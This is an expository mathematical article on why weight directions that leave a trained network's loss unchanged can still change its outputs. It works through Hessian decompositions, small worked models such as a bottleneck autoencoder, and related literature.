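# Weight directions that preserve training loss but change network outputs

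## Weights, outputs and loss: three meanings of "nothing changed"

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which is the average, over the training examples, of a score comparing each prediction with its label, the right answer that comes with the example. When training ends, the weights can nearly always still move in some directions without raising the loss. Many such moves leave the predictions unchanged. Others change the predictions, which can get worse on some examples and better on others by amounts that cancel in the average, so the training loss stays the same.

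### From weights to outputs to loss

Two steps lead from the weights to the loss. Take n training examples with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ, and write θ for the list of all p weights. The network f turns θ and an input into an output of m numbers, for instance one number for each class in a classification task. Stacking the outputs on all the training inputs gives the output vector F(θ), which has nm entries. A loss function then compares this vector with the labels and returns a single number:

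L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. For predicting quantities, the usual choice is squared error, ℓ = ½‖f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ‖².

Reducing a network's outputs to a loss discards a lot of information. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and examined them on 10,000 training images, with ten outputs per image. The outputs on those images form a vector with 100,000 entries, while the loss is a single number.

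*The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) describes fitting geometrically. The labels are one point in a space of nm dimensions, and the output vector is another. Under squared error, the loss is proportional to the squared distance between them. As the weights vary, the output vector traces out a surface, and the best fit is the point on that surface nearest the labels. Weight settings with the same outputs map to the same point, whereas those with the same loss need only map to points on the same sphere centred on the labels. The paper's toy model fits a sum of two decaying exponentials, with decay rates θ₁ and θ₂, to three noisy data points. Its surface is a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space that does not pass through the labels, so even the best fit has nonzero loss.

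Four definitions carry most of what follows.

- The residual is output minus label, r = F(θ) − y. For losses other than squared error, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the output takes its place.
- The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, J = ∂F/∂θ. A small weight change δ moves the output vector by approximately Jδ.
- The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, H = ∂²L/∂θ², and it splits into a part built from J and a part that depends on the residuals.
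- A minimum is a weight setting with no lower loss nearby. Under squared error the gradient there satisfies ∇L = (1/n) Jᵀr = 0, and vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every direction v.

A minimum requires only that Jᵀr be zero, so r itself can be nonzero. A network that cannot fit every label converges to a point where r, the vector of its remaining errors, is orthogonal to every change in the outputs that J allows.

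Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers through and returns zero for negative ones. It has no derivative at zero, where its graph has a kink, but this is harmless here. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that for almost every weight setting, almost every input avoids the kinks.

### Three standards

What does it mean to say that a weight change did nothing? Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, sort weight changes by what they preserve. Applied to a change from θ to θ′ in a trained network, their scheme yields three standards:

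1. Same outputs: f(θ′, xᵢ) = f(θ, xᵢ) for every training example.
2. Same loss on every example: ℓ(f(θ′, xᵢ), yᵢ) = ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ) for every training example.
3. Same average loss: L(θ′) = L(θ).

If the weights don't change, the network's outputs don't change, and neither does the training loss. The loss on each example depends on the weights only through the output on that example, and the training loss is the average of these losses.

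Identical outputs do not imply identical weights, and identical loss does not imply identical outputs. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which depends only on the predicted probability of the correct class, as *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains. Suppose the correct class gets probability 0.4 and two wrong classes get 0.3 each. If the wrong classes shift to 0.5 and 0.1, the loss on the example stays at −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, but the network's top choice changes from right to wrong. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) gives a similar example of two classifiers, one correct and one mistaken, with the same cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues give a case without labels, in which the loss depends only on the inner products between a network's outputs on pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together then changes every nonzero output but leaves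 the loss on every pair unchanged.

Equal average loss is an even weaker condition, because the losses on individual examples can change. Suppose a network predicts one number per example, and its errors on two examples are 7 and 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the two losses are 24.5 and 0.5, and their average is 12.5. If a weight change makes both errors 5, each loss becomes 12.5 and the average stays the same. In a compensating change like this one, loss increases on some examples offset decreases on others.

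With one predicted number per example and squared error, outputs can change along a continuous path of equal training loss only if some examples' losses rise while others fall. If an example's loss stays fixed, so does the size of its error, and the error cannot change sign without passing through zero. With several outputs per example, or with three or more classes, the outputs can change even while every example's loss stays fixed. For classifiers, whether the outputs change also depends on what counts as an output. Matveev and colleagues use the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every raw score changes the scores without changing any probability.

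Zhao and colleagues study symmetries, transformations that preserve the loss or the function at every weight setting. For a trained network, the question concerns only one weight setting and the directions leading away from it. A direction can be flat there because of a coincidence in the data, even without a symmetry.

### How flat is flat

"Flat" has several meanings too, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. For a step of size t in direction v, the loss is

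L(θ + tv) = L(θ) + t ∇L·v + ½t² vᵀHv + terms in t³ and beyond.

A loss-flat direction leaves the average loss unchanged, and an output-flat direction leaves the output vector unchanged, in one of four senses.

| Sense | Loss-flat | Output-flat |
|---|---|---|
| To first order | ∇L·v = 0 | Jv = 0 |
| To second order | also vᵀHv = 0 | also zero second derivative of every output along v |
| Exactly along a curve θ(t) | L(θ(t)) stays constant | F(θ(t)) stays constant |
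| Within a tolerance ε | L changes by at most ε | F moves by at most ε |

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so every direction preserves the loss to first order. The corresponding condition on the outputs, Jv = 0, is still restrictive. The useful comparison is therefore between the second-order condition on the loss, vᵀHv = 0, and Jv = 0.

A direction can pass the second-order test without giving a path of constant loss. With a single weight w and loss w⁴, the second derivative at w = 0 is zero, but any movement raises the loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn of such quartic directions and of minima that form a cross. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has a zero Hessian at the origin, and either weight can move alone without changing the loss, but moving both raises it. Counting the Hessian's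 zero eigenvalues, which correspond to principal directions with no curvature, would give two free dimensions, although the network can use only one at a time.

Paths through weight space that leave a network's function exactly unchanged are often curved. Familiar weight changes that preserve the function on every input include multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c while dividing its outgoing weights by c, swapping two hidden units together with their weights, and applying linear transformations that cancel each other to the query and key matrices of an attention layer. The rescaling traces a curve as c varies, and Matveev and colleagues show that the curve's starting direction v satisfies Jv = 0. However, a straight step of size t in that direction multiplies the unit's contribution to the next layer by (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². At t = 0.1, the contribution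 falls by one percent, whereas it stays constant along the curve.

Moving through a flat region of a real network requires dealing with both problems. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) do this by repeated correction, using a loss that measures distance from the original network's outputs. They treat a direction as flat when its Hessian eigenvalue is below a chosen fraction of the largest one, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. They take a small step in the flat directions, undo the drift with a few steps of gradient descent, and recompute the Hessian when the loss passes a threshold. The resulting path is flat within a tolerance, but this doesn't show that an exactly flat curve exists near it.

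The cut-off for counting a direction as flat is a choice, and the data may offer little help in making it. In three fitted models, including one from cell biology, Transtrum and colleagues found that the Hessian eigenvalues spanned some 15 to 17 orders of magnitude and were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between directions that matter and directions that do not. The number of flat directions in models like these therefore depends on the tolerance chosen.

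Tolerances can also apply to the loss itself. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) consider all weight settings whose training loss exceeds the trained network's by less than ε. A similar set in statistics, the Rashomon set, contains every model whose loss is within ε of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how models in this set can disagree on individual inputs, which is called predictive multiplicity. This disagreement shows that models with nearly equal loss can have different outputs, but not that a flat path joins them, since they may come from separate training runs and be far apart in weight space. A loss tolerance also permits rare-input changes, which alter outputs strongly on very few examples. If the loss rises by 5 on one example in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005.

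### The same outputs on which inputs?

A weight change can preserve every output on the training set and still change outputs on other inputs. Suppose a single ReLU unit computes max(0, wx + b) and is active on only one training input, x = 2. Raising w by a small amount t and lowering b by 2t keeps the output at x = 2 fixed but raises the output at x = 3 by t.

Grigsby and colleagues make the distinction precise by counting the independent ways small weight changes can move the outputs. On a finite set of inputs, this count is the rank of J, which they call the batch functional dimension. Its largest value over all finite sets is the functional dimension, which describes the function as a whole. The number of idle directions can vary between weight settings of the same architecture, as their opening example shows. The network has one input, two hidden ReLU units, one ReLU output and seven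 weights. At some settings, its graph has two bends, two slopes and a height that can all vary, so the functional dimension is five. The two idle directions rescale the hidden units. At other settings, one hidden unit is active only where the output unit is already off, and it pushes the output unit further below zero. The graph then has one adjustable bend and one adjustable slope, so the functional dimension is two and five directions are idle.

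If a network has more weights than outputs on a finite training set, some weight directions must be idle, meaning that they leave those outputs unchanged to first order. The largest digit classifier that Matveev and colleagues trained has 152,970 weights and 100,000 outputs, so it has at least 52,970 independent idle directions. Their smallest has only 26,506 weights, so counting alone doesn't guarantee that it has any.

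From here on, "same outputs" means the same outputs on the training set, unless a sentence names other inputs. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) uses the same convention when grouping weight settings by their behavior. This convention means that outputs and loss are compared on the same inputs. The training loss is computed only on the training set, so changes that occur only on other inputs don't affect it. Less obviously, the loss can also stay the same when outputs change on the training examples themselves.

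### Why the test matters

Interpretability researchers often study a trained network's weights directly to work out what it computes. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weights with no part in the computation obscure the structure of the rest. In an attention head, for instance, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so the entries of either matrix alone are partly arbitrary. Adam and colleagues raise the same concern about interpreting the size of individual weights. The natural remedy is to find the directions in weight space that have no effect and discard them.

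Whether a weight direction "does nothing" depends on the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that splits a network's weights into components that add up to the whole, with as few as possible mattering on any given input. This method tests whether the components that matter are enough to compute the network's output, no matter which of the others are removed. A method that discards a direction because changing it leaves the training loss the same tests only the loss, and could discard weights that determine which examples the network gets right.

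Hebbar's essay equated the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum with the rank of the Jacobian, which amounts to saying that the two tests agree there. A reader objected that behavior could change while the loss stayed constant. Hebbar conceded that this was technically possible at a local minimum, "although probably extremely rare", but offered no calculation. Two years later, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a replacement for the training loss because points of equal loss can be different functions unless the network achieves the optimal loss. Neither work establishes which loss-flat directions still change the outputs at a minimum with nonzero loss, or how many there are.

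## Why the two kinds of flatness agree at zero loss and can part at nonzero loss

At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian determines which directions are loss-flat to second order. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. The first depends on how fast the outputs change with the weights, and the second depends on how the outputs curve and how far they are from the labels. Under squared error, the second part is zero when the network fits every label exactly, so the loss-flat directions are the ones that don't change the outputs to first order. When errors remain, the two parts can cancel along a direction that does change the outputs, leaving the loss flat to second order.

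### The two terms

Take squared error and a step of size t in direction v. To second order, the output vector moves along

F(θ + tv) ≈ F(θ) + t Jv + ½t² a,

where a lists the second derivatives of the outputs along v. Its k-th entry is vᵀ(∇²Fₖ)v, and it is zero if output k moves in a straight line. Subtracting the labels, squaring and dividing by 2n gives

L(θ + tv) ≈ L(θ) + (t/n) r·Jv + (t²/2n)(‖Jv‖² + r·a).

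The curvature of the loss along v is therefore

vᵀHv = (1/n)(‖Jv‖² + r·a),

or, as a matrix,

H = (1/n) JᵀJ + (1/n) Σₖ rₖ ∇²Fₖ.

The first part, the Gauss-Newton term, is never negative. It is the Hessian the loss would have if the network were replaced by its straight-line approximation, and it is named after a fitting method that uses it in place of the full Hessian. The second part, the residual-curvature term, multiplies each output's error by that output's bending and can have either sign. This term comes from the network's nonlinearity, and Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) call it the Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*.

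Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, derive the version for other losses:

H = (1/n) JᵀAJ + (1/n) Σₖ rₖ ∇²Fₖ.

Here rₖ is the derivative of an example's loss with respect to output k, and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, A is the identity matrix.

### Where the two tests agree

If every residual is zero, the residual-curvature term disappears. Under squared error this leaves vᵀHv = ‖Jv‖²/n, which is zero exactly when Jv = 0, so the Hessian and the Jacobian have the same rank. The two kinds of flatness also agree along whole curves, not just to second order, because the loss is zero only where the outputs equal the labels. A path that keeps the loss at zero therefore keeps the outputs fixed.

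The two kinds of flatness can differ only if the loss is nonzero and the outputs are nonlinear in the weights. In a linear model, F(θ) = Xθ for some fixed matrix X, the vector a is zero in every direction, so the residual-curvature term vanishes however large the errors are. Under squared error, this leaves vᵀHv = ‖Xv‖²/n.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) proves a stronger property for linear regression, that all solutions give the same fitted values, with or without a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Suppose two optimal weight settings gave different output vectors. At the midpoint between the two settings, a linear model outputs the average of those vectors. If the loss is strictly convex, its value there would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

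This argument doesn't assume a good fit, and Tibshirani extends it to any differentiable, strictly convex loss, though a minimum may not exist without a penalty. The weights may not be unique, even though every solution gives the same predictions on the training examples. When there are more weights than examples, adding any vector that X maps to zero to one solution gives another. At least one coefficient is then positive in some solutions and negative in others, so interpreting it would be misleading.

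The outputs of a linear model fill a plane, which has only one point nearest the labels, while a curved surface can have many.

### Compensation is ordinary

At a minimum Jᵀr = 0, so for every direction v

Σᵢ rᵢ·(Jv)ᵢ = 0.

Each summand is the rate at which one example's loss changes along v. At every minimum, these rates sum to zero in every direction, so if one example's loss rises to first order, some other example's loss falls. Second-order terms are what normally raise the total loss.

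The smallest case has one weight, a model f = w that ignores its input, and two examples with labels 0 and 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the best weight is w = 0.5, where the errors are 0.5 and −0.5 and each loss is 0.125. Moving w to 0.51 changes the losses to 0.13005 and 0.12005, a rise of 0.00505 on one example and a fall of 0.00495 on the other. The first-order parts of these changes, ±0.005, cancel, but each change also includes a second-order part of ½(0.01)² = 0.00005, so the sum of the two losses rises by 0.0001.

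The individual changes are about fifty times the net change, and this ratio depends on the step. Moving w to 0.6 instead changes the losses by +0.055 and −0.045. This step is ten times longer, so the canceling part grows tenfold, but the net change grows a hundredfold, to 0.01. A compensating change can therefore look flat within a tolerance if the step is short, even though vᵀHv is 1 here and the direction is not flat to second order.

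Something similar happens while real networks train. *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, a 2023 paper, describes paired groups of training examples that pull the same internal feature in opposite directions. In one pair from its language data, the sequences in one group end with a colon followed by "the", and those in the other end with a colon followed by a line break. Making a line break more likely after a colon lowers the loss on the second group and raises it on the first. Because these networks are still training, the two effects need not balance as they do at a minimum.

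Minima with nonzero residuals can exist only where the Jacobian J does not let small weight changes adjust all nm outputs independently. If it did, Jᵀr = 0 would force r to be zero. In the two-label example, both outputs equal w and the errors are 0.5 and −0.5, so a small change in w that shrinks one error enlarges the other. The smallest of Matveev and colleagues' digit classifiers also cannot adjust all its outputs independently, because it has fewer weights than outputs.

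### How the two tests part

A direction that moves the outputs has a positive Gauss-Newton term. To be loss-flat to second order it needs a residual-curvature term that cancels this exactly:

r·a = −‖Jv‖².

The minus sign means that the outputs must bend toward the labels as they move. At a minimum, the outputs start moving at right angles to the line joining them to the labels, and the condition requires their path to bend like a circle centred on the labels, with radius equal to the size of the error, ‖r‖. The loss rises if the path bends less than this and falls if it bends more, in which case the starting point was not a minimum. Small models can meet the condition exactly, as the examples in the next section do.

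The implication also fails in the other direction, because Jv = 0 does not guarantee a loss-flat direction. Take f = w² and a single example with label −1. The loss is

½(w² + 1)² = ½ + w² + ½w⁴.

At w = 0 the output's first derivative J is zero, but its second derivative is 2 and the residual is 1, so the Hessian is 2 and the loss curves upward. Moving w to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.01 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.51005. Changing the label to 0 makes the loss ½w⁴, whose Hessian at w = 0 is zero. With label 1, the Hessian there is −2, so w = 0 is a local maximum of the loss. The Jacobian at w = 0 is zero for all three labels.

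This is consistent with the rule that unchanged outputs mean unchanged loss, because the output w² does change, though not to first order. If Jv and a are both zero, both terms of the loss curvature are zero, so the loss is also flat to second order in that direction.

The term r·a also explains why errors often make no difference. An error contributes to this term only if its output has a nonzero second derivative along the weight direction. Rhee and Byun (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Accuracy and Indefinite Hessians*, construct a model with three weights and two outputs in which the first output curves along one weight and the second does not depend on that weight. All of the error is on the second output, so the residual-curvature term is zero along that weight. In the two-label example, the errors 0.5 and −0.5 multiply the second derivative of the same output, so their contributions would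 cancel even if the model were curved. A network that maps an input to the average of its conflicting labels has nonzero loss, but that input contributes nothing to the residual-curvature term.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no activation function between them, show the same effect on a larger scale. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) shows that their residual-curvature term depends on the errors only through the errors' average product with the inputs. Ordinary least squares makes this average zero even when it cannot fit the labels. If every layer is wide enough to represent the least-squares solution, the Hessian at the network's global minimum therefore equals its Gauss-Newton term, even if the loss there is nonzero.

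Before training, the term is not negligible. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and eight weights, the formulas of Singh and colleagues give a Gauss-Newton term of rank four and a full Hessian of rank eight at a typical random initialization. So four independent weight directions leave the outputs unchanged to first order, but the Hessian has no flat directions. When the average product of errors and inputs reaches zero, the Hessian's rank falls to four.

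As Dauphin and colleagues point out, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer. Away from the kinks, a = 0 for every change confined to a single layer, so under squared error such a change is loss-flat to second order only if Jv = 0. Cancellation therefore requires changing the weights of at least two layers together. With the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, a can be nonzero even when only one layer changes.

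Experiments by Dauphin and colleagues give good evidence that the residual-curvature term matters during training, though they don't establish how large the term is at the end. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into each weight update. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU networks both reached 76.8 percent test accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As the penalty coefficient rose to 0.1, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse. Giving the ReLU an artificial second derivative, or removing the GELU's, changed how well the penalty worked.

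### Small errors are not zero errors

When a network fits its labels almost perfectly, the absolute difference between its loss Hessian and the Gauss-Newton term is small. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) shows that if no output's second derivative exceeds C in any unit direction, dropping the residual-curvature term changes the Hessian by at most C times the sum of the absolute residuals, ignoring the common factor 1/n.

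The bound also limits how far the two tests can differ. In a unit direction that is loss-flat to second order, ‖Jv‖² equals −r·a, which is at most C times the sum of the absolute errors. With C = 1 and a sum of 0.01, ‖Jv‖ can be as large as 0.1. This limit on output movement shrinks only with the square root of the error, so cutting the errors by a factor of a hundred cuts the limit by a factor of ten.

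In directions with Jv = 0, however, the residual-curvature term provides all the curvature, even if it is tiny. Rhee and Byun study this problem for squared error plus a ridge penalty, which adds λ/2 times the squared distance of the weights from a chosen centre. They compare the full Hessian with an approximation consisting of the Gauss-Newton term plus the penalty's curvature. Where Jv = 0, the approximation's curvature is only λ, and the residual-curvature term can easily be larger than a small λ, even when the residual is small.

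Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the approximation is off by less than 31 percent in every direction at every global minimum. The same set of low-loss weights also contains a point where the approximation is off by at least 187.5 percent in some direction, and where the true loss curves downward although the approximation curves upward. Low loss alone therefore does not show that the residual-curvature term is safe to drop. The point with the large error is not a minimum, however, so the theorem does not show that trained networks end up at such points.

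### The 2022 exchange

In an essay, Hebbar considered regression with one output per example, squared error and more weights than examples. Hebbar argued that the ranks are equal because a first-order change in the outputs becomes a second-order change in the loss. A footnote gave the Hessian as 2JᵀJ, which omits the residual-curvature term (the factor of 2 appears because the loss was neither halved nor averaged). Hebbar set the minimum loss to zero for simplicity, but subtracting a constant from the loss does not make the residuals zero.

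The commenter who objected that behavior could change at constant loss then wrote out both terms of the chain rule. The commenter reasoned that the second term contains the first derivative of the loss, which is zero at a minimum, so under squared error the ranks agree at any local minimum after all. Hebbar replied that this was still false, but edited the reply to admit no longer being sure.

The reply is right that the mistake is confusing two gradients. At a minimum, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero, but the residual-curvature term contains r, the gradient with respect to the outputs. In the two-label example, r = (0.5, −0.5) and both entries of J are 1, so Jᵀr = 0 even though r is nonzero.

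The Jacobian and the loss Hessian can have different ranks at a minimum under squared error. For example, the model f = w² with label −1 has its minimum at w = 0, where the Jacobian has rank zero and the loss Hessian has rank one. Adding weights that don't affect the output gives the model more weights than examples, as in Hebbar's setting, without changing either rank.

Hebbar first narrowed the claim to global minima, where the ranks supposedly agree "without exception", and then to "a perfect-behavior global min" of a regression task. Only the second version is correct. In the w² example, the ranks differ at w = 0, which is a global minimum because w² is closest to −1 there.

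This confusion is common. Best McKay and colleagues write that the Gauss-Newton matrix is identical to the full Hessian at a minimum, without any condition on the residuals. In *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, Granziol (2020) describes a related, typical misconception that the two matrices coincide once a classifier makes no mistakes on its training set.

### What changes under cross-entropy

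In the reply, Hebbar also extended the perfect-fit claim beyond squared error, though only parts of the extension are correct. Hebbar argued that the ranks agree whenever A, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, is diagonal, and listed cross-entropy among the losses that qualify, provided the outputs are probabilities rather than raw scores.

When the residuals are zero, H = (1/n)JᵀAJ, where A is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. H has the same rank as J if A is positive definite, meaning that every nonzero change in the outputs has positive curvature. A does not have to be diagonal, and a diagonal A with zeros on its diagonal does not meet this condition. For example, the loss ¼(f − y)⁴, one of a family that Best McKay and colleagues examine, has second derivative 3(f − y)². This is zero at a perfect fit, so H is also zero, however strongly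 the outputs depend on the weights.

When the outputs are raw scores that softmax turns into a vector of probabilities p, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ on each example. This matrix sends the vector of all ones to zero. Changing a weight that shifts all the scores equally therefore gives Jv ≠ 0 but doesn't affect the loss, because the probabilities stay the same. Treating the probabilities as the outputs removes this discrepancy.

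Ordinary labels put all the probability on one class. With these labels, cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class has probability 1, and as Granziol explains, a softmax needs infinite scores for that. No perfect-fit minimum exists at finite weights, so the claim about probabilities does not apply there.

Zero loss guarantees that the Jacobian and Hessian have equal rank under squared error, but not under cross-entropy, even if the softmax is replaced with a function that can reach probability 1. For example, suppose the correct class has probability 1 − w² and the wrong class w². The loss is −ln(1 − w²), or about w² near w = 0. At w = 0, the loss and the Jacobian are both zero, but the Hessian is 2. The residual-curvature term remains despite the perfect fit because the derivative of −ln p at p = 1 is −1, not zero. The same calculation applies to binary cross-entropy.

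The claim holds when the labels are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and the network matches them. If the label gives class c probability q_c, the corresponding diagonal entry of A is 1/q_c, which is positive. The first derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's probabilities are all −1. Because those probabilities always sum to one, their second derivatives with respect to the weights sum to zero, so the residual-curvature term vanishes. The loss is still positive at the perfect match. For example, it is about 0.61 with two classes and a label of 0.3 and 0.7.

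Most classifiers train on ordinary labels, and a very low loss does not make their Hessian a pure Gauss-Newton matrix. Granziol trained the image classifier VGG-16 on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly, with a loss of about 0.001. The smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian was −0.004 or lower. The Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues here, so the negative curvature must have come from the residual-curvature term. The network was therefore not at a minimum of its training loss, because a small step one way or the other along the corresponding eigenvector would have lowered the loss. Granziol also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so even a fully converged run would have ended at a minimum of the penalized loss rather than of the cross-entropy alone.

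## Examples in which outputs change and the loss does not

In very small models, the outputs can change along a weight direction in which the two parts of the Hessian cancel exactly. One such model, with four weights, has the same loss everywhere on a loop of weight settings, but moving a quarter of the way around the loop swaps which example it gets right and which it gets wrong.

### A bottleneck with no preferred direction

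An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own inputs. Take a linear one with two inputs, one hidden unit, two outputs and no biases, and train it on two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only one number gets through the hidden unit, so the network cannot reproduce both. It can, however, project them onto a line. If the line makes an angle t with the horizontal axis, the output for (1, 0) is (cos²t, cos t sin t), and the squared error is

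(1 − cos²t)² + cos²t sin²t = sin²t (sin²t + cos²t) = sin²t.

The same calculation gives a squared error of cos²t for (0, 1). The two squared errors sum to 1 at every angle, so the training loss, which is half their mean, is always 0.25.

| Angle t | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 1 |
| 30° | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.25 and 0.75 |
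| 45° | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 90° | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0 |

When the line is at 0°, the network reproduces the first example perfectly and returns zeros for the second. At 90° it does the reverse. Turning the line between those positions raises the loss on one example by exactly as much as it lowers the loss on the other, however far it turns.

No other weight setting does better. The network has four weights, two in the encoder (the layer into the hidden unit) and two in the decoder (the layer out of it). Each pair is a vector in the plane. If the encoder's vector has angle α, the decoder's has angle β, and the product of their lengths is c, then expanding the squares gives a total squared error of

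2 − 2c cos(α − β) + c².

The cosine is at most 1, so the total is at least 2 − 2c + c² = 1 + (1 − c)² ≥ 1. The total equals 1 only when c = 1 and the angles are equal. The ratio of the two lengths and the common angle can still vary. Changing the ratio has no effect on the outputs, but changing the angle does.

At t = 0, both vectors are (1, 0). Tilting both to (1, ε) changes the output for (1, 0) to (1, ε) and the output for (0, 1) to (ε, ε²). To first order, the outputs change at right angles to the remaining error, and ‖Jv‖² = 1 + 1 = 2. To second order, the second coordinate of the output for (0, 1) also rises toward its label, with second derivative 2. The residual in that coordinate is −1, so r·a = −2, and the two parts of the Hessian cancel along this direction.

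This example depends on the autoencoder having no biases. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows that a linear autoencoder with biases behaves like one without them on data whose mean has been subtracted. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on one line, so after subtracting their mean, a single hidden unit can reproduce both exactly, with zero loss. Adding the examples (−1, 0) and (0, −1) brings the mean to zero, and the total squared error is then 2 at every angle, with or without biases.

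### Forty flat directions out of eighty

The example generalizes to n inputs and k hidden units, with k smaller than n. The training set has n examples, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, so the data vary equally in every direction. With encoder matrix W₁ and decoder matrix W₂, the network multiplies its input by W = W₂W₁, which has rank at most k. The total squared error is ‖I − W‖², the sum of the squared entries of I − W.

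Training therefore amounts to finding the best rank-k approximation to the identity matrix. The Eckart–Young theorem, which Kunin and colleagues use for the general problem, gives a solution that keeps the matrix's k largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. The identity has n singular values, all equal to 1, so any k of them can be kept. Every orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace is therefore a best approximation, with total squared error n − k. *Sensitivity of low-rank matrix recovery* (Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2021) gives the smallest example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which has a family of best rank-one approximations.

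How many independent directions lead from one minimum to others?

- To reach a nearby subspace, tilt each of its k basis vectors toward the n − k directions outside it. Tilts within the subspace leave it where it was. This takes k(n − k) numbers, and each such tilt changes the outputs.
- To keep the projection but change the weights, replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹, where G is any invertible k × k matrix. This takes k² numbers and changes no output.

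The output-changing and output-preserving flat dimensions total kn, half the number of weights, 2kn. With n = 10 and k = 4, the network has 80 weights, 24 output-changing flat dimensions and 16 output-preserving ones. Its total squared error stays at 6 as the weights move along these dimensions.

A formula from Singh and colleagues confirms part of the count. By this formula, the Gauss-Newton term for this network has rank k(2n − k) = 64, which leaves 80 − 64 = 16 directions that preserve the outputs to first order. The other 64 change the outputs. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven's formulas for the curvature of the set of rank-k matrices let us calculate how steeply the loss rises in each. The table compares the loss curvature with the Gauss-Newton curvature, ‖Jv‖²/n.

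| Weight change | Dimensions | Loss curvature divided by Gauss-Newton curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the factors with G | 16 | Both are zero |
| Tilt encoder and decoder together | 24 | 0 |
| Stretch or mix outputs within the subspace | 16 | 1 |
| Tilt encoder and decoder in opposite ways | 24 | 2 |

The two-input network has four dimensions, one of each kind: the ratio of the lengths, the common angle, the product c, and the difference between the angles.

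At the same minimum, the residual-curvature term thus cancels the Gauss-Newton curvature in 24 dimensions and doubles it in 24 others, so leftover errors can increase the curvature of the loss as well as flatten it.

Weight decay does not remove the 24 output-changing dimensions unless it is strong enough to push all the weights to zero. The penalty is the same for a subspace in any orientation, and so is the error when the data vary equally in every direction. Weight decay does reduce the output-preserving dimensions from 16 to 6, because, as Kunin and colleagues show, penalizing the squared weights of both layers restricts G to rotations and reflections.

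Unequal variances remove the flat directions that change outputs. Lengthening the second example in the two-input case to (0, 1.1) changes the total squared error of a projection to sin²t + 1.21 cos²t = 1 + 0.21 cos²t, which is smallest only at 90°. Kunin and colleagues assume distinct singular values, so their minimum is unique apart from G. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) uses a network with sixteen inputs, four hidden units and data whose variances are evenly spaced between 1 and 16. The best network projects onto the four directions with the largest variances. Of its 128 weight dimensions, 16 are flat at the minimum, and all 16 preserve the outputs. Equal variances would add 48 flat dimensions that change the outputs.

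### Flat to second order only

In the bottleneck, the output vector stays at exactly the same distance from the labels however far the line turns. Outputs can also drift away from that distance so slowly that the Hessian does not register it. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, gives an example with a single weight a. The model is a normal distribution over points in the plane, with variance 1 in each direction and its centre at

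(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

The data come from a normal distribution of the same shape centred at the origin. The model's centre never gets there, so no value of a fits. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the data. For distributions of this shape it equals a constant plus half the squared distance between the two centres:

½(a² + a⁴ − a² + 1) = ½ + ½a⁴.

The a² terms cancel. The loss is smallest at a = 0, where the model's centre is (0, 1), and rises from there by a⁴/2, so its second derivative at the minimum is zero.

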